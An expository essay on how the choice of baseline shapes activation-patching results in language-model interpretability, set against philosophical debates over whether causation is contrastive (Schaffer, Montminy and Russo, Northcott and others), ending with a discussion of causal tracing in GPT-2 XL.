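# Contrastive causation and the choice of baseline in activation patching

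## Patching a network and choosing what to compare it with

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a given output. A researcher runs the network, replaces one of its internal values with another, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, the researcher counts the part that held the value as a cause of the output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers study a trained network's parts to work out what computation it performs. They use this method mostly on language models.

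Every activation patching experiment needs a replacement value, called a baseline, and nothing in the network determines which one to use. Philosophers recognize a similar problem in everyday causal claims. Suppose Anna took the slow train and arrived late. Taking the slow train made her late compared with taking the express, but not compared with walking, which would have made her later still. Contrastivists hold that causation itself is relative to alternatives, called contrasts, which speakers often leave unstated. Invariantists hold that the slow train either caused the lateness or did not, whatever anyone compares it with. In activation patching, the experimenter has to specify the alternative to run the experiment.

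### Inside a language model

A language model takes a text and predicts what comes next. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), their account of a patching tool for people outside the field, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is any internal value computed along the way. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

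At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it, so at any point it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

The components that add to the residual stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted mixture of the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, transforming it, and adding the result at the current position. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by learned weights, applies a non-linear function, multiplies again, and adds the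 result back.

After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the finished vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own. Researchers therefore often work with the logit difference, which is the logit for one next token minus the logit for a chosen alternative.

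Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the logits can be split into contributions from each component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum with one term for each attention head, each MLP layer and the original token. A normalisation step rescales the stream before the final multiplication, so the sum is exact only if one holds that scale fixed. It is still close enough to make it seem that the question "how much did this component contribute?" has a single answer.

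### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the same model. The procedure uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from the clean one in some chosen respect. In their example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

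1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the value stored from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component then recomputes.

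If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts and that the output depends on. Repeating the third run for every head or MLP layer shows where the effect is large.

To put a number on the effect, Zhang and Nanda take the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" in each run and compute

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

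Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and patching one head brings it to 2. The effect is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the patch restored the clean behaviour completely, and 0 means that it did nothing. The calculation therefore uses the corrupted prompt twice, to produce the run that receives the patch and to set the zero of the scale.

### Noising and denoising

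The recipe above, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, is called denoising. Noising does the reverse, putting activations from the corrupted run into a run on the clean prompt, where the behaviour is present. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that the two directions answer different causal questions. If denoising a component brings "Paris" back even with the Colosseum still in the prompt, the clean activation there was sufficient to restore the behaviour. If noising a component destroys "Paris", the clean activation there was necessary to maintain it.

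"Sufficient" and "necessary" both depend on which two prompts are compared. Both prompts here are in English, name a landmark, and end in "is in", so the parts of the model that handle those features do the same thing in both runs, and the patch doesn't need to supply it. "Sufficient" therefore means sufficient given everything the two prompts have in common. "Necessary" means that replacing the activation with this particular substitute changes the answer. An activation from a prompt about the Louvre, which is also in Paris, might have left the answer as "Paris".

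Noising and denoising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In both circuits, components X and Y feed into a third component Z, and both X and Y are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. In the first circuit, Z switches on only if X and Y are both on. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one doesn't restore it, because the other is still off. In the second circuit, Z switches on if either is on. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising just one has no effect, because the other keeps Z on. A researcher who patches one component at a time and in only one direction will therefore overlook X and Y in one of the two circuits.

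Real models have both structures. A head that depends on the output of an earlier head behaves like the first circuit. The second has a counterpart in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found "backup" heads there that take over a job when the heads that normally do it are disabled. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this with an old problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. When two causes are each enough to produce the effect, removing either one alone leaves the effect in place, so the test misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that in practice backup heads tend to make up only some of the loss, so the original component still shows an effect, though one that understates its contribution.

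For the same reasons, a null result does not prove that the patched component lacks relevant information. In the circuit where Z needs both inputs, X carries half of the relevant information, but putting X's clean activation into a corrupted run still changes nothing. So Lincroft and colleagues go too far when they write that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

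Heimersheim and Nanda's other toy example shows how patching results depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer that responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the token vectors as all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, since its clean activation already incorporates what the earlier parts did. If a researcher instead replaces only "Peace", the head copies "Nobel" in both runs. Swapping its activation between them then has no effect, although the model cannot produce "Prize" without it.

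### What to put in the component's place

Taking the replacement from a second prompt is only one option. Researchers call it ablation when they aim to delete a component's contribution, and the literature has four common ways of doing this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that people use "activation patching" to refer to all of these methods.

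Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It needs no second prompt, and *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for inspecting the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, lists it for cases where no contrasting pair of inputs is available. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Removing that constant gives them inputs unlike any in training. Mueller makes an exception for units that are normally zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any moment.

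Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over some set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever stays constant. If a head outputs a different name on each prompt, averaging removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name. Averaging over a more varied set removes more information.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on one other input. Noising with a corrupted prompt is the same method. The main argument for it, as Mueller and colleagues report, is that the component only takes values it would actually take on some input. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over zero and mean ablation because a well-chosen second prompt changes one feature and holds the others fixed.

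Gaussian-noise ablation adds random numbers to the vectors of key input tokens, such as those for "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda scale the noise to three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. A component's replacement value is whatever it computes from the noised input. Researchers typically use the noised run as the corrupted run in denoising, and restore clean activations to it one at a time.

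Ablation also serves to test groups of components. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out some task. To check the claim they ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write as the percentage of the logit difference recovered:

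faithfulness = 100 × (F(correct) − F(incorrect)) / (M(correct) − M(incorrect)).

M is the full model's logits, and F is the logits when everything outside the circuit is ablated. At 100 per cent, the circuit alone produces the same logit difference as the full model.

*MIB* modifies this fraction by subtracting the logit difference of the fully ablated model from both the numerator and the denominator, so that a score of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) used that formula to score a community-wide circuit-finding competition, and took all the ablation values from a second, counterfactual input. Where the ablation values come from can reverse the conclusion about a circuit.

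### Five against two

Suppose a network's output is a logit difference equal to the sum of two components, A and B, neither of which feeds into the other. A contributes 5 on every prompt. B contributes 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the output is 7 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one. We start from the clean run and replace one component at a time.

| Replacement value | Drop when A is replaced | Drop when B is replaced |
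| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| Value on the corrupted prompt | 0 | 2 |
| Mean over the two prompts | 0 | 1 |

With zeros as the replacement values, A is much more important than B. With values from the corrupted prompt, A has no effect, because the experiment replaces a 5 with a 5. With averages, B's effect is half as large and A still has none. Denoising would not resolve this disagreement, because patching in either direction gives the same result when the output is a plain sum. Putting A's clean value into the corrupted run changes nothing, and putting B's in raises the output from 5 to 7.

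Faithfulness scores also depend on the baseline. If the proposed circuit is B alone, it recovers 2 out of 7, about 29 per cent, with A set to zero, and looks like a failure. With A set to its value on the corrupted prompt, the same circuit recovers 7 out of 7. If the proposed circuit is A alone, the plain formula gives 5 out of 7, about 71 per cent, under either ablation. The *MIB* formula with corrupted-prompt values gives A a score of (5 − 5)/(7 − 5) = 0, because the empty circuit already gives 5.

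There are decent arguments for calling either A or B the cause of the output. A contributes most of the 7, and without it the output would fall to 2. But A does the same thing on every prompt, so it cannot explain why the model responds differently to this prompt than to the other, which is a reason to choose B. Two people could measure every activation in the network correctly and still disagree about which is the cause.

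A is a realistic example of what Wang and colleagues worry about, a constant average output on which later components may depend. Zhang and Nanda mention a rough counterpart in a real network, the first MLP layer of GPT-2, which strongly influences the output whatever the task. But that layer's activation varies with the prompt, so the layer shows up in their patching results, whereas A never could because it is constant.

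Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in words. A model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Patching between the two prompts locates the components that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden. It misses any component that the swap doesn't affect. They name two candidates, the components that determine that the answer should be a country and those that detect that the sentence is about a political leader. The model needs these to produce "Germany" at all, but like A, they do the same work on both prompts, so patching with this pair won't reveal them.

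What patching locates depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variations on the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching with an Italian version locates where the model stores the language of the text. Patching with a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" locates what determines which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. By the same reasoning, someone looking for the political-leader component could keep Merkel in both prompts and change "is the leader of" to "was born in".

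Interpretability researchers now say this openly. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments use two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content. But researchers still tend to report results as "component B is responsible for behaviour E", which leaves out the corrupted prompt.

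A fuller sentence has the form "this activation rather than that one caused this output rather than that one." The activation and its replacement make up the cause-side contrast, and the output and the alternative that the measure compares it with make up the effect-side contrast. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposed the same four-place form for causation in general, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* words as "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". In the Merkel case, a component's activation on "Angela Merkel" rather than its activation on "Joe Biden" caused the model to favour "Germany" rather than "America". In the disagreement over the sum, the two sides are making different claims, and both are true. A's being 5 rather than 0 caused the output to be 7 rather than 2, and B's being 2 rather than 0 caused it to be 7 rather than 5.

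## The three-way train switch: is causation itself contrastive?

In *Causal Contextualism* (2012), Schaffer applies the four-place form to everyday causal claims. One of his examples is a railway switch with three settings. On the broken setting, the train goes down a broken track to disaster. On the local setting, it reaches the station slowly, and on express, it gets there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive at the station. Did setting the switch to local cause them to arrive?

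Whether setting the switch to local caused the passengers to arrive depends on which other setting one has in mind. Someone who thought the switch was on broken, and wonders how the train escaped disaster, would say yes. Someone who expected express, and isn't considering broken, would say no, because the passengers arrive on both local and express. Adding "rather than" clauses makes the two answers compatible. Setting the switch to local rather than broken caused the passengers to arrive, and setting it to local rather than express did not. Schaffer points out that both phrases describe the same event, since the switch was set only once, so the difference between the answers must come from the alternatives.

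His rough test for such claims is that c rather than c* causes e rather than e* if and only if e* would have occurred had c* occurred. The actual cause and effect are c and e, and their contrasts are c* and e*. In every row below, the actual setting is local and the actual outcome is a slow arrival.

| Contrast to local | Contrast to arriving slowly | What the other setting would have led to | Causal claim |
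| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken | Derailing | Derailing | True |
| Express | Derailing | Arriving swiftly | False |
| Express | Arriving swiftly | Arriving swiftly | True |
| Broken | Arriving swiftly | Derailing | False |

Schaffer finds four versions of contrastivism in the literature. Some philosophers give a contrast only to the cause, some only to the effect, and some to both. A fourth version gives a contrast to every event under consideration, including any between the cause and the effect. Schaffer defends giving contrasts to both cause and effect, but would be equally happy with the fourth version, which comes close to causal modelling. In a causal model, each event becomes a variable with a list of values it could have taken. Other philosophers make causal claims relative to a default state or to a whole model, but Schaffer thinks these claims need only be relative to contrasts.

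The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the metaphysics of causation gives an argument against treating only one side of the causal relation as contrastive. Suppose one domino knocks over a second, which knocks over a third. The second domino's fall is an effect of the first one's and a cause of the third's. If effects have contrasts and causes don't, the second fall has a contrast in the first link but not in the next, so the two links don't form a chain.

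### The moderate smoker

Hitchcock (1996), in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, works within a probabilistic theory of causation, on which causes change how likely their effects are. Moderate smoking makes lung cancer more likely than abstaining does, but less likely than heavy smoking does. Hitchcock concludes that moderate smoking is causally relevant to lung cancer only relative to a particular alternative.

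Unless one fixes the contrasts, the causal claim has no definite truth value. Philosophers call this the argument from determinacy. The effect needs a contrast for the same reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a painter named Pablo is choosing between blue, red and green. His choosing blue rather than red causes the canvas to be blue rather than red, but it doesn't cause the canvas to be blue rather than green.

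Critics reply that a two-place test already gives an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* sets out the philosopher David Lewis's test, on which one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. If Jane would have stayed healthy had she not smoked moderately, then her smoking caused her cancer, and nobody needs to mention an alternative.

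But "had she not smoked moderately" doesn't specify what she would have done instead. Schaffer illustrates the problem with "if John had not kissed Mary". If the stress is on "John", we imagine someone else kissing Mary; if it is on "kissed", a handshake; and if it is on "Mary", John kissing another person. He also quotes the philosopher James Woodward's observation that any manipulation of a cause changes it to some specific alternative. So Lewis's test uses a contrast too, but the reader has to supply it. Researchers likewise have to choose an alternative whenever they ablate a component.

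Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, have a better reply. They accept that causes make a difference and that a difference requires alternatives, but they deny that the conversation chooses them. On their account, "c causes e" is true if and only if, roughly:

1. c and e are distinct events that both occur, and
2. there is some relevant alteration c* of c such that, had c* occurred, an event e* significantly different from e would have occurred.

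An alteration is a possible alternative that did not happen. Removing the cause altogether always counts as a relevant alteration, as does anything between the actual cause and its removal. If someone put 10 milligrams of poison in a cup of coffee, the relevant alterations include 9 milligrams, 8 milligrams and none. The word "significantly" excludes trivial influences, such as the pull of a distant planet on a rock thrown at a bottle. Abstaining removes the smoking altogether, so Jane's moderate smoking caused her cancer, whatever anyone compares it with.

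Montminy and Russo argue that Schaffer's two conversations about the train seem to be about different facts. If the switch started on broken and someone moved it to local, the move plainly caused the passengers to arrive, and no one would be tempted to deny this even if the speakers mentioned the express. If the switch was very unlikely to be on broken, the same causal claim is arguably false. Neither answer depends on what the speakers have in mind.

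They also give an example that keeps the facts fixed. An assassin puts 5 milligrams of poison into a victim's coffee after considering 10, and either dose would have killed. Suppose that in some conversation the 10-milligram dose is the only alternative anyone has in mind, and people wish the victim had survived. On Schaffer's view, it should then be true to say that putting 5 milligrams in the coffee was not a cause of the victim's death, but nobody would say that.

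The poisoning is good evidence that the conversation doesn't settle what a plain causal sentence means. It doesn't count against the four-place relation, because everyone can agree that using 5 milligrams rather than 10 made no difference to whether the victim died. In effect, Montminy and Russo count a plain causal sentence as true when at least one pair of contrasts passes Schaffer's test, provided that the alternative to the cause is relevant and the change in the effect is significant. They can therefore accept the same four verdicts about the train as Schaffer does. They disagree with him about the sentence with no "rather than". Schaffer thinks context picks out one row of the table, while Montminy and Russo think the sentence is true if any suitable row is.

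### All of the alternatives or none

So far each event has had one contrast at a time, but people often have several alternatives in mind. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, therefore gives the cause a class of contrasts, C*, and the effect another, E*. He finds that causation is well defined only in what he calls uniform cases, where either all or none of the members of C* bear the right relation to members of E*.

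Suppose that in the train case C* contains broken and express, and E* contains only derailing. Broken would have led to a derailing and express would not, so C* is mixed, and the question of whether local caused the arrival has no well-defined answer. Jane's case has the same problem if the class of alternatives contains both abstaining and heavy smoking. Montminy and Russo would say yes in both cases, as long as the one alternative that makes the difference is relevant.

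Northcott's restriction is inconvenient, but it forces the speaker to notice that two questions have been mixed together. A plain "yes" hides this, and an average can too. When researchers average a component's effect over many corrupted prompts, a middling result could mean a moderate effect on all of them or a large effect on only half.

Northcott also appeals to a case from Hitchcock. Two assassins, Captain and Assistant, are stalking Victim. Captain yells "Fire!" and Assistant fires, but Victim hears the yell, ducks and survives. As Montminy and Russo recount, Northcott adds details to make it clearer whether the yell caused Victim's survival. In one version, a crowd is carrying Victim out of range, so Victim would have survived anyway and the yell was not the cause. In the other, the assassins have a good position on a balcony and Captain was about to give a silent signal, so the yell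 saved Victim.

Montminy and Russo object that these are two different situations, and any theory allows a causal claim to be true in one situation and false in another. They are right, so Northcott's pair of stories is weak evidence that context matters. But we can ask both questions about the balcony situation alone. Yelling rather than signalling silently caused Victim to survive, but yelling rather than giving no order did not, since Assistant would not have fired without an order.

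In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) draws a more radical conclusion from the two assassins and a series of similar puzzles. He doubts that philosophers should look for "the" causal relation, and thinks they should describe the many ways events can depend on one another.

### The gardener and the Queen

Contrasts also help explain how an absence can be a cause. If a gardener fails to water some flowers and they wilt, his failure seems to have caused the wilting, yet a failure to water seems to be nothing at all, and it is hard to see how nothing could cause something. Schaffer discussed such cases in an earlier paper, *Contrastive Causation* (2005), which, according to Weber and De Bal, uses contrasts to resolve five paradoxes. He takes "the gardener's failing to water the flowers" to refer to what the gardener actually did, such as watching television, with watering as the contrast.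 On this reading, watching television rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than blossom. The cause is an ordinary event, and the watering that didn't happen is only the alternative to it.

Some philosophers reject this because they see no problem to solve. They think facts, including negative ones, can be causes, or they deny that absences cause anything. Montminy and Russo accept Schaffer's reading of the gardener, but point out that the same reasoning applies to the Queen of England. She did not water the flowers either, and they would have blossomed if she had. Her reigning on her throne rather than watering them would therefore also have caused them to wilt, which almost everyone thinks is false.

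They report Schaffer as answering that the claim about the Queen can be true, but that people resist it because they find it so unrealistic that she would water someone's flowers. In *Causal Contextualism*, however, Schaffer rejects explanations of this type, arguing that people not only avoid the supposedly true sentence but also assert its negation. He credits this argument to Sarah McGrath, who applied it to the Queen and the flowers.

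Montminy and Russo prefer to exclude the Queen by adding to their account of relevance. An alternative is also relevant, they say, if it would have come about in virtue of some norm, which may be statistical, moral, social, prudential, or about how a thing is supposed to function. The gardener has a contract to water the flowers, while the Queen has no reason to. An owner who neglects the flowers to care for a sick mother still causes them to wilt, because the owner also had a reason, though a weaker one, to water them. They think causation still doesn't depend on the conversation, since the norms apply to the situation whoever is discussing it. But on this account human interests help determine what causes what, and a contrastivist could restrict contrasts in the same way.

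In a talk titled *Contrastive Causation*, Reiss argues that contrasts solve few puzzles unless one can say which are admissible. Suppose that he had a full English breakfast and is now giving a talk. The breakfast did not cause the talk. But if he had eaten poisoned porridge instead, or died in a meteorite shower, he would not have given the talk, so the breakfast counts as a cause if any contrast is allowed. He thinks that which alternatives are admissible has to depend on context, meaning the beliefs, desires and opportunities of the people in the situation, together with the presuppositions and norms of whoever is analysing it.

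Reiss then argues that contrasts are redundant once the context is given, because the context determines them. This doesn't follow. In his own definition, context supplies an alternative to the cause and an alternative to the effect, and the causal claim is true if the alternative effect depends on the alternative cause. The claim's truth therefore still depends on the contrasts, and the context is a means of finding them. If two contexts supply the same pair of contrasts, the claim has the same truth value in both under his definition.

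His examples of doctors are more troubling for contrastivists. A doctor who induces labour changes the date of a birth, but people don't normally say that she caused the birth. Suppose, though, that the army drafts only men born in the second half of the year. A doctor who delays a birth until July may well get the blame when the child later has to fight. Reiss concludes that values affect causal judgements by influencing both the choice of contrasts and whether people call something a cause, a preventer or a mere change in timing. A contrastivist can answer that being born in July rather than June led to the draft, which explains the blame. But that doesn't explain why people commonly say that a killer who hastens a death causes it, and rarely say that a doctor who delays one does.

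### The dog and the bomb

Causation seems to be transitive, meaning that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. In a well-known counterexample, a terrorist is about to detonate a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites the finger off. The bite causes him to press the button with his left forefinger, and his pressing it causes the explosion. Yet the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion, since the bomb would have gone off anyway.

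Schaffer's explanation, as Montminy and Russo set it out, is that the middle event's contrast changes between the first causal link and the second. The bite caused the terrorist to press with his left forefinger rather than his right. His pressing with his left forefinger rather than walking away caused the bomb to explode rather than remain intact. If the middle contrast is kept the same in both links, one of them is false. If the contrast is pressing with the right forefinger, the second link is false, because the bomb would have exploded either way. If it is walking away, the first link is false, because without the bite he would have pressed with his right forefinger. The two links therefore don't form a causal chain from the bite to the explosion.

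Schaffer adds a version in which the chain holds. Suppose the dog was meant to bite off the terrorist's head. Its biting off a finger rather than the head caused him to press the button rather than die, and his pressing the button rather than dying caused the bomb to explode. In this version, the dog's biting off a finger rather than the head does seem to have caused the explosion.

Montminy and Russo reply that he has again changed the facts. The new story includes a dog that might well have killed the man, so the fatal bite is a relevant alteration and their own account makes the actual bite a cause. They take the original story to be a real counterexample to transitivity but see little problem with that, because each step leads to the next and so the bite still belongs to the explosion's causal history. Production, in which something flows from cause to effect, is transitive, but making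 a difference need not be. They suggest that people expect causation to be transitive because they think of it as production.

In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell similarly traces the transitivity puzzle to an equivocation between two concepts of cause. In the two-component toy network, A made the larger contribution, while B made the difference between the prompts.

Schaffer's diagnosis of the dog case is convincing, but his general claim that causation is transitive under fixed contrasts is harder to defend if we use his rough test. Suppose a woman doesn't win the lottery, keeps her job and has enough money. If she had won, she would have quit, and if she had quit, she would have been short of money. By the test, her not winning rather than winning caused her to keep her job rather than quit, and her keeping it rather than quitting caused her to have enough money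 rather than too little. But if she had won, she would have had plenty, so her not winning did not cause her to have enough.

A contrastivist could say that the middle contrast has shifted, from quitting with a fortune to quitting without one. In that case "quitting" was too vague a contrast, and keeping a chain intact requires specifying much more of the alternative situation. Noising and denoising can disagree about a component for a similar reason.

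### False, or merely unhelpful?

The traditional explanation of why causal talk varies is that speakers leave out truths that aren't useful to the conversation. An engineer who finds that poor road conditions contributed to an accident says that they caused it, while a detective interested in the drunk driver says that they did not. On Lewis's view, both the road and the driver are causes, and the purposes of the conversation determine which is worth mentioning. Eric Swanson has also discussed why it may be inappropriate to say a true causal sentence. Philosophers call this kind of explanation pragmatic because it concerns how people use a sentence rather than what the sentence means.

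Schaffer has three arguments against it. Paul Grice's theory of conversation, the most developed one, gives speakers rules such as being truthful, informative and relevant, and only the relevance rule seems to apply here. But irrelevant truths don't sound false. Kierkegaard tells of a madman who keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!", and nobody who hears him doubts that the earth is round. By contrast, if the tennis player John McEnroe becomes tense and serves awkwardly, "McEnroe's tension caused him to serve" sounds false, since he was going to serve anyway.

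Schaffer next points out that people assert the opposite, as the detective does. If the claim about the road were true but irrelevant, its denial would be both irrelevant and false, and the detective would have no reason to make it. Finally, speakers can normally cancel a misleading suggestion. Someone who praises a job candidate's handwriting can add that she is also an excellent philosopher. But adding "I don't mean that it was the only factor" doesn't make the sentence about McEnroe's tension any more acceptable.

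Montminy and Russo explain the denials by expansion, in which speakers convey a fuller thought than their words express. They accept that an ordinary misleading suggestion wouldn't explain them. A parent who says "you're not going to die" to a child with a scraped knee means "from this scrape", and that fuller thought is true although the child is mortal. They apply this to a case in which stress seems to change the truth of a causal claim. "Socrates's drinking hemlock *at noon* caused his death" sounds wrong, because hemlock would have killed him at any hour. They say the sentence is true, but the stress falsely conveys that the time mattered. Stress has the same effect in "driving on the right *at noon* is illegal in the UK", and few people would conclude from this that legality is a relation to contrasts.

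The comparison with driving is persuasive, and it weakens the argument from denials. But on Montminy and Russo's own account, the speaker conveys that drinking the hemlock at noon as opposed to some other time caused the death. They have moved the contrast from the meaning of the sentence to what the speaker conveys, and they still need it to explain what people accept and deny. To explain the McEnroe example, they must also treat his tension as a borderline cause of his serve, so that the causal claim has no determinate truth value, and add that the sentence falsely presupposes that being tense mattered to whether he served.

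Contrastivists also have trouble with causal sentences that don't state their contrasts. If "awkward serve" brings to mind a graceful serve, then "painful death" should bring to mind a painless one. But then "the assassin's poisoning of the coffee caused the victim's painful death" should be false whenever the victim would otherwise have lived, and Montminy and Russo rightly take it to be true. Schaffer admits that he can't explain how a sentence gets its two contrasts. The question under discussion might supply one set of alternatives, but he needs two, and sometimes it supplies neither, as when a king has eaten soup and died and people ask only whether there was a connection. The usual linguistic tests for hidden variables also don't reveal any in "cause".

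A contrastivist doesn't have to win this argument about language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares causation to motion. "The rock is moving" appears to attribute a property to the rock alone, but physicists discovered that things move only relative to a frame of reference. Causation could likewise be relative to contrasts, even if the word "cause" has no argument place for them. The case for the four-place relation then depends on whether it describes the facts better than a two-place one. In the moderate smoker example it does, because the invariantist's claim that moderate smoking caused the cancer is true but leaves out that heavy smoking would have been more dangerous.

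### What would Susan have done instead?

Someone might accept all this for smoking in general but deny it for Jane. Steglich-Petersen's *A Reply to Céspedes' Defense of Causal Contrastivism* (2016) restates an argument from 2012 against contrasts in singular causation, where one particular event causes another. He allows that contrasts may belong in general causal claims and in explanations.

In Steglich-Petersen's example, Susan steals a bicycle and the police arrest her. Someone then claims that her stealing the bicycle rather than buying it caused her arrest. On the contrastive account, this claim is true if she would have avoided arrest by buying the bicycle, even if she would never have bought it. Steglich-Petersen thinks it matters what she would have done instead. He finds it contradictory to make the claim and then add that if she hadn't stolen the bicycle, she would have stolen some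 skis. In his view, "A rather than A* caused B" implies that A* would have happened if A had not.

Céspedes (2015), in *A Defense of the Contrastive Theory of Causation*, objects that the two statements contradict each other only if one already accepts that implication, so the argument is circular. He also gives a counterexample in which Susan is a kleptomaniac who likes to steal large items. Had she not stolen the bicycle, she would have stolen something else and presumably been arrested anyway. Her stealing the bicycle rather than buying it still caused her arrest. What she would have done instead may affect whether the claim is sensible to make, but Céspedes denies that it affects whether the claim is true.

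Steglich-Petersen answers the charge of circularity well. An intuition about a case can support a principle even if the intuition is correct only when the principle is. Philosophers reason this way when they use examples of lucky true beliefs to show that knowledge requires more than justified true belief. He says less about the kleptomaniac, replying that Céspedes gives no argument for his verdict and that the verdict conflicts with the intuition about the skis. He also concedes that this intuition isn't enough on its own to make the case against contrastivism, and that he needs the other half of his 2012 paper, which develops a two-place account of what "rather than" sentences mean.

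Céspedes has the stronger argument. A lawyer could tell the kleptomaniac that she was under arrest because she stole the bicycle rather than paying for it, and she could not defend herself by saying that she would otherwise have taken the skis. Steglich-Petersen's principle would also rule out much of what researchers say about networks. When they put an activation from the Colosseum prompt into a run on the Eiffel Tower prompt, they learn what the model would do with that activation, but they have no reason to think the component would have produced it if it had not produced the actual one.

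## Recalling where a landmark is: noise or another landmark as the corrupted prompt

The best-known patching experiment on factual recall compared a landmark with random noise. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They called their method causal tracing and mainly used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. A year later, Zhang and Nanda ran the experiment with a second landmark in place of the noise, and the main result was much weaker.

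### Causal tracing

In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is "The Space Needle", and the model has to supply "Seattle". Causal tracing is denoising with a noised run as the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues add Gaussian noise only to the subject's tokens, at the three standard deviations that Zhang and Nanda later adopted. In each restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activation at one token position and one layer.

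The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of an activation is the right answer's probability in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues averaged both effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, with ten samples of noise for each fact. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 per cent to about 8.5 per cent, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points.

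Restoring the residual stream at one position and layer at a time had large effects in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring only the vector at this token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the total effect.

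That vector combines the outputs of many components, so this result doesn't show which of them matter. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The MLP effect peaked around layer 17.

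They also restored a clean residual stream while holding the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not have this effect. They inferred that the middle MLP layers process the subject and add stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They then built an editing method, ROME, which rewrites the weights of one middle MLP layer so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example.

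Some traces differ from the average. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". In a few traces, no MLP layers within the subject's name seemed decisive.

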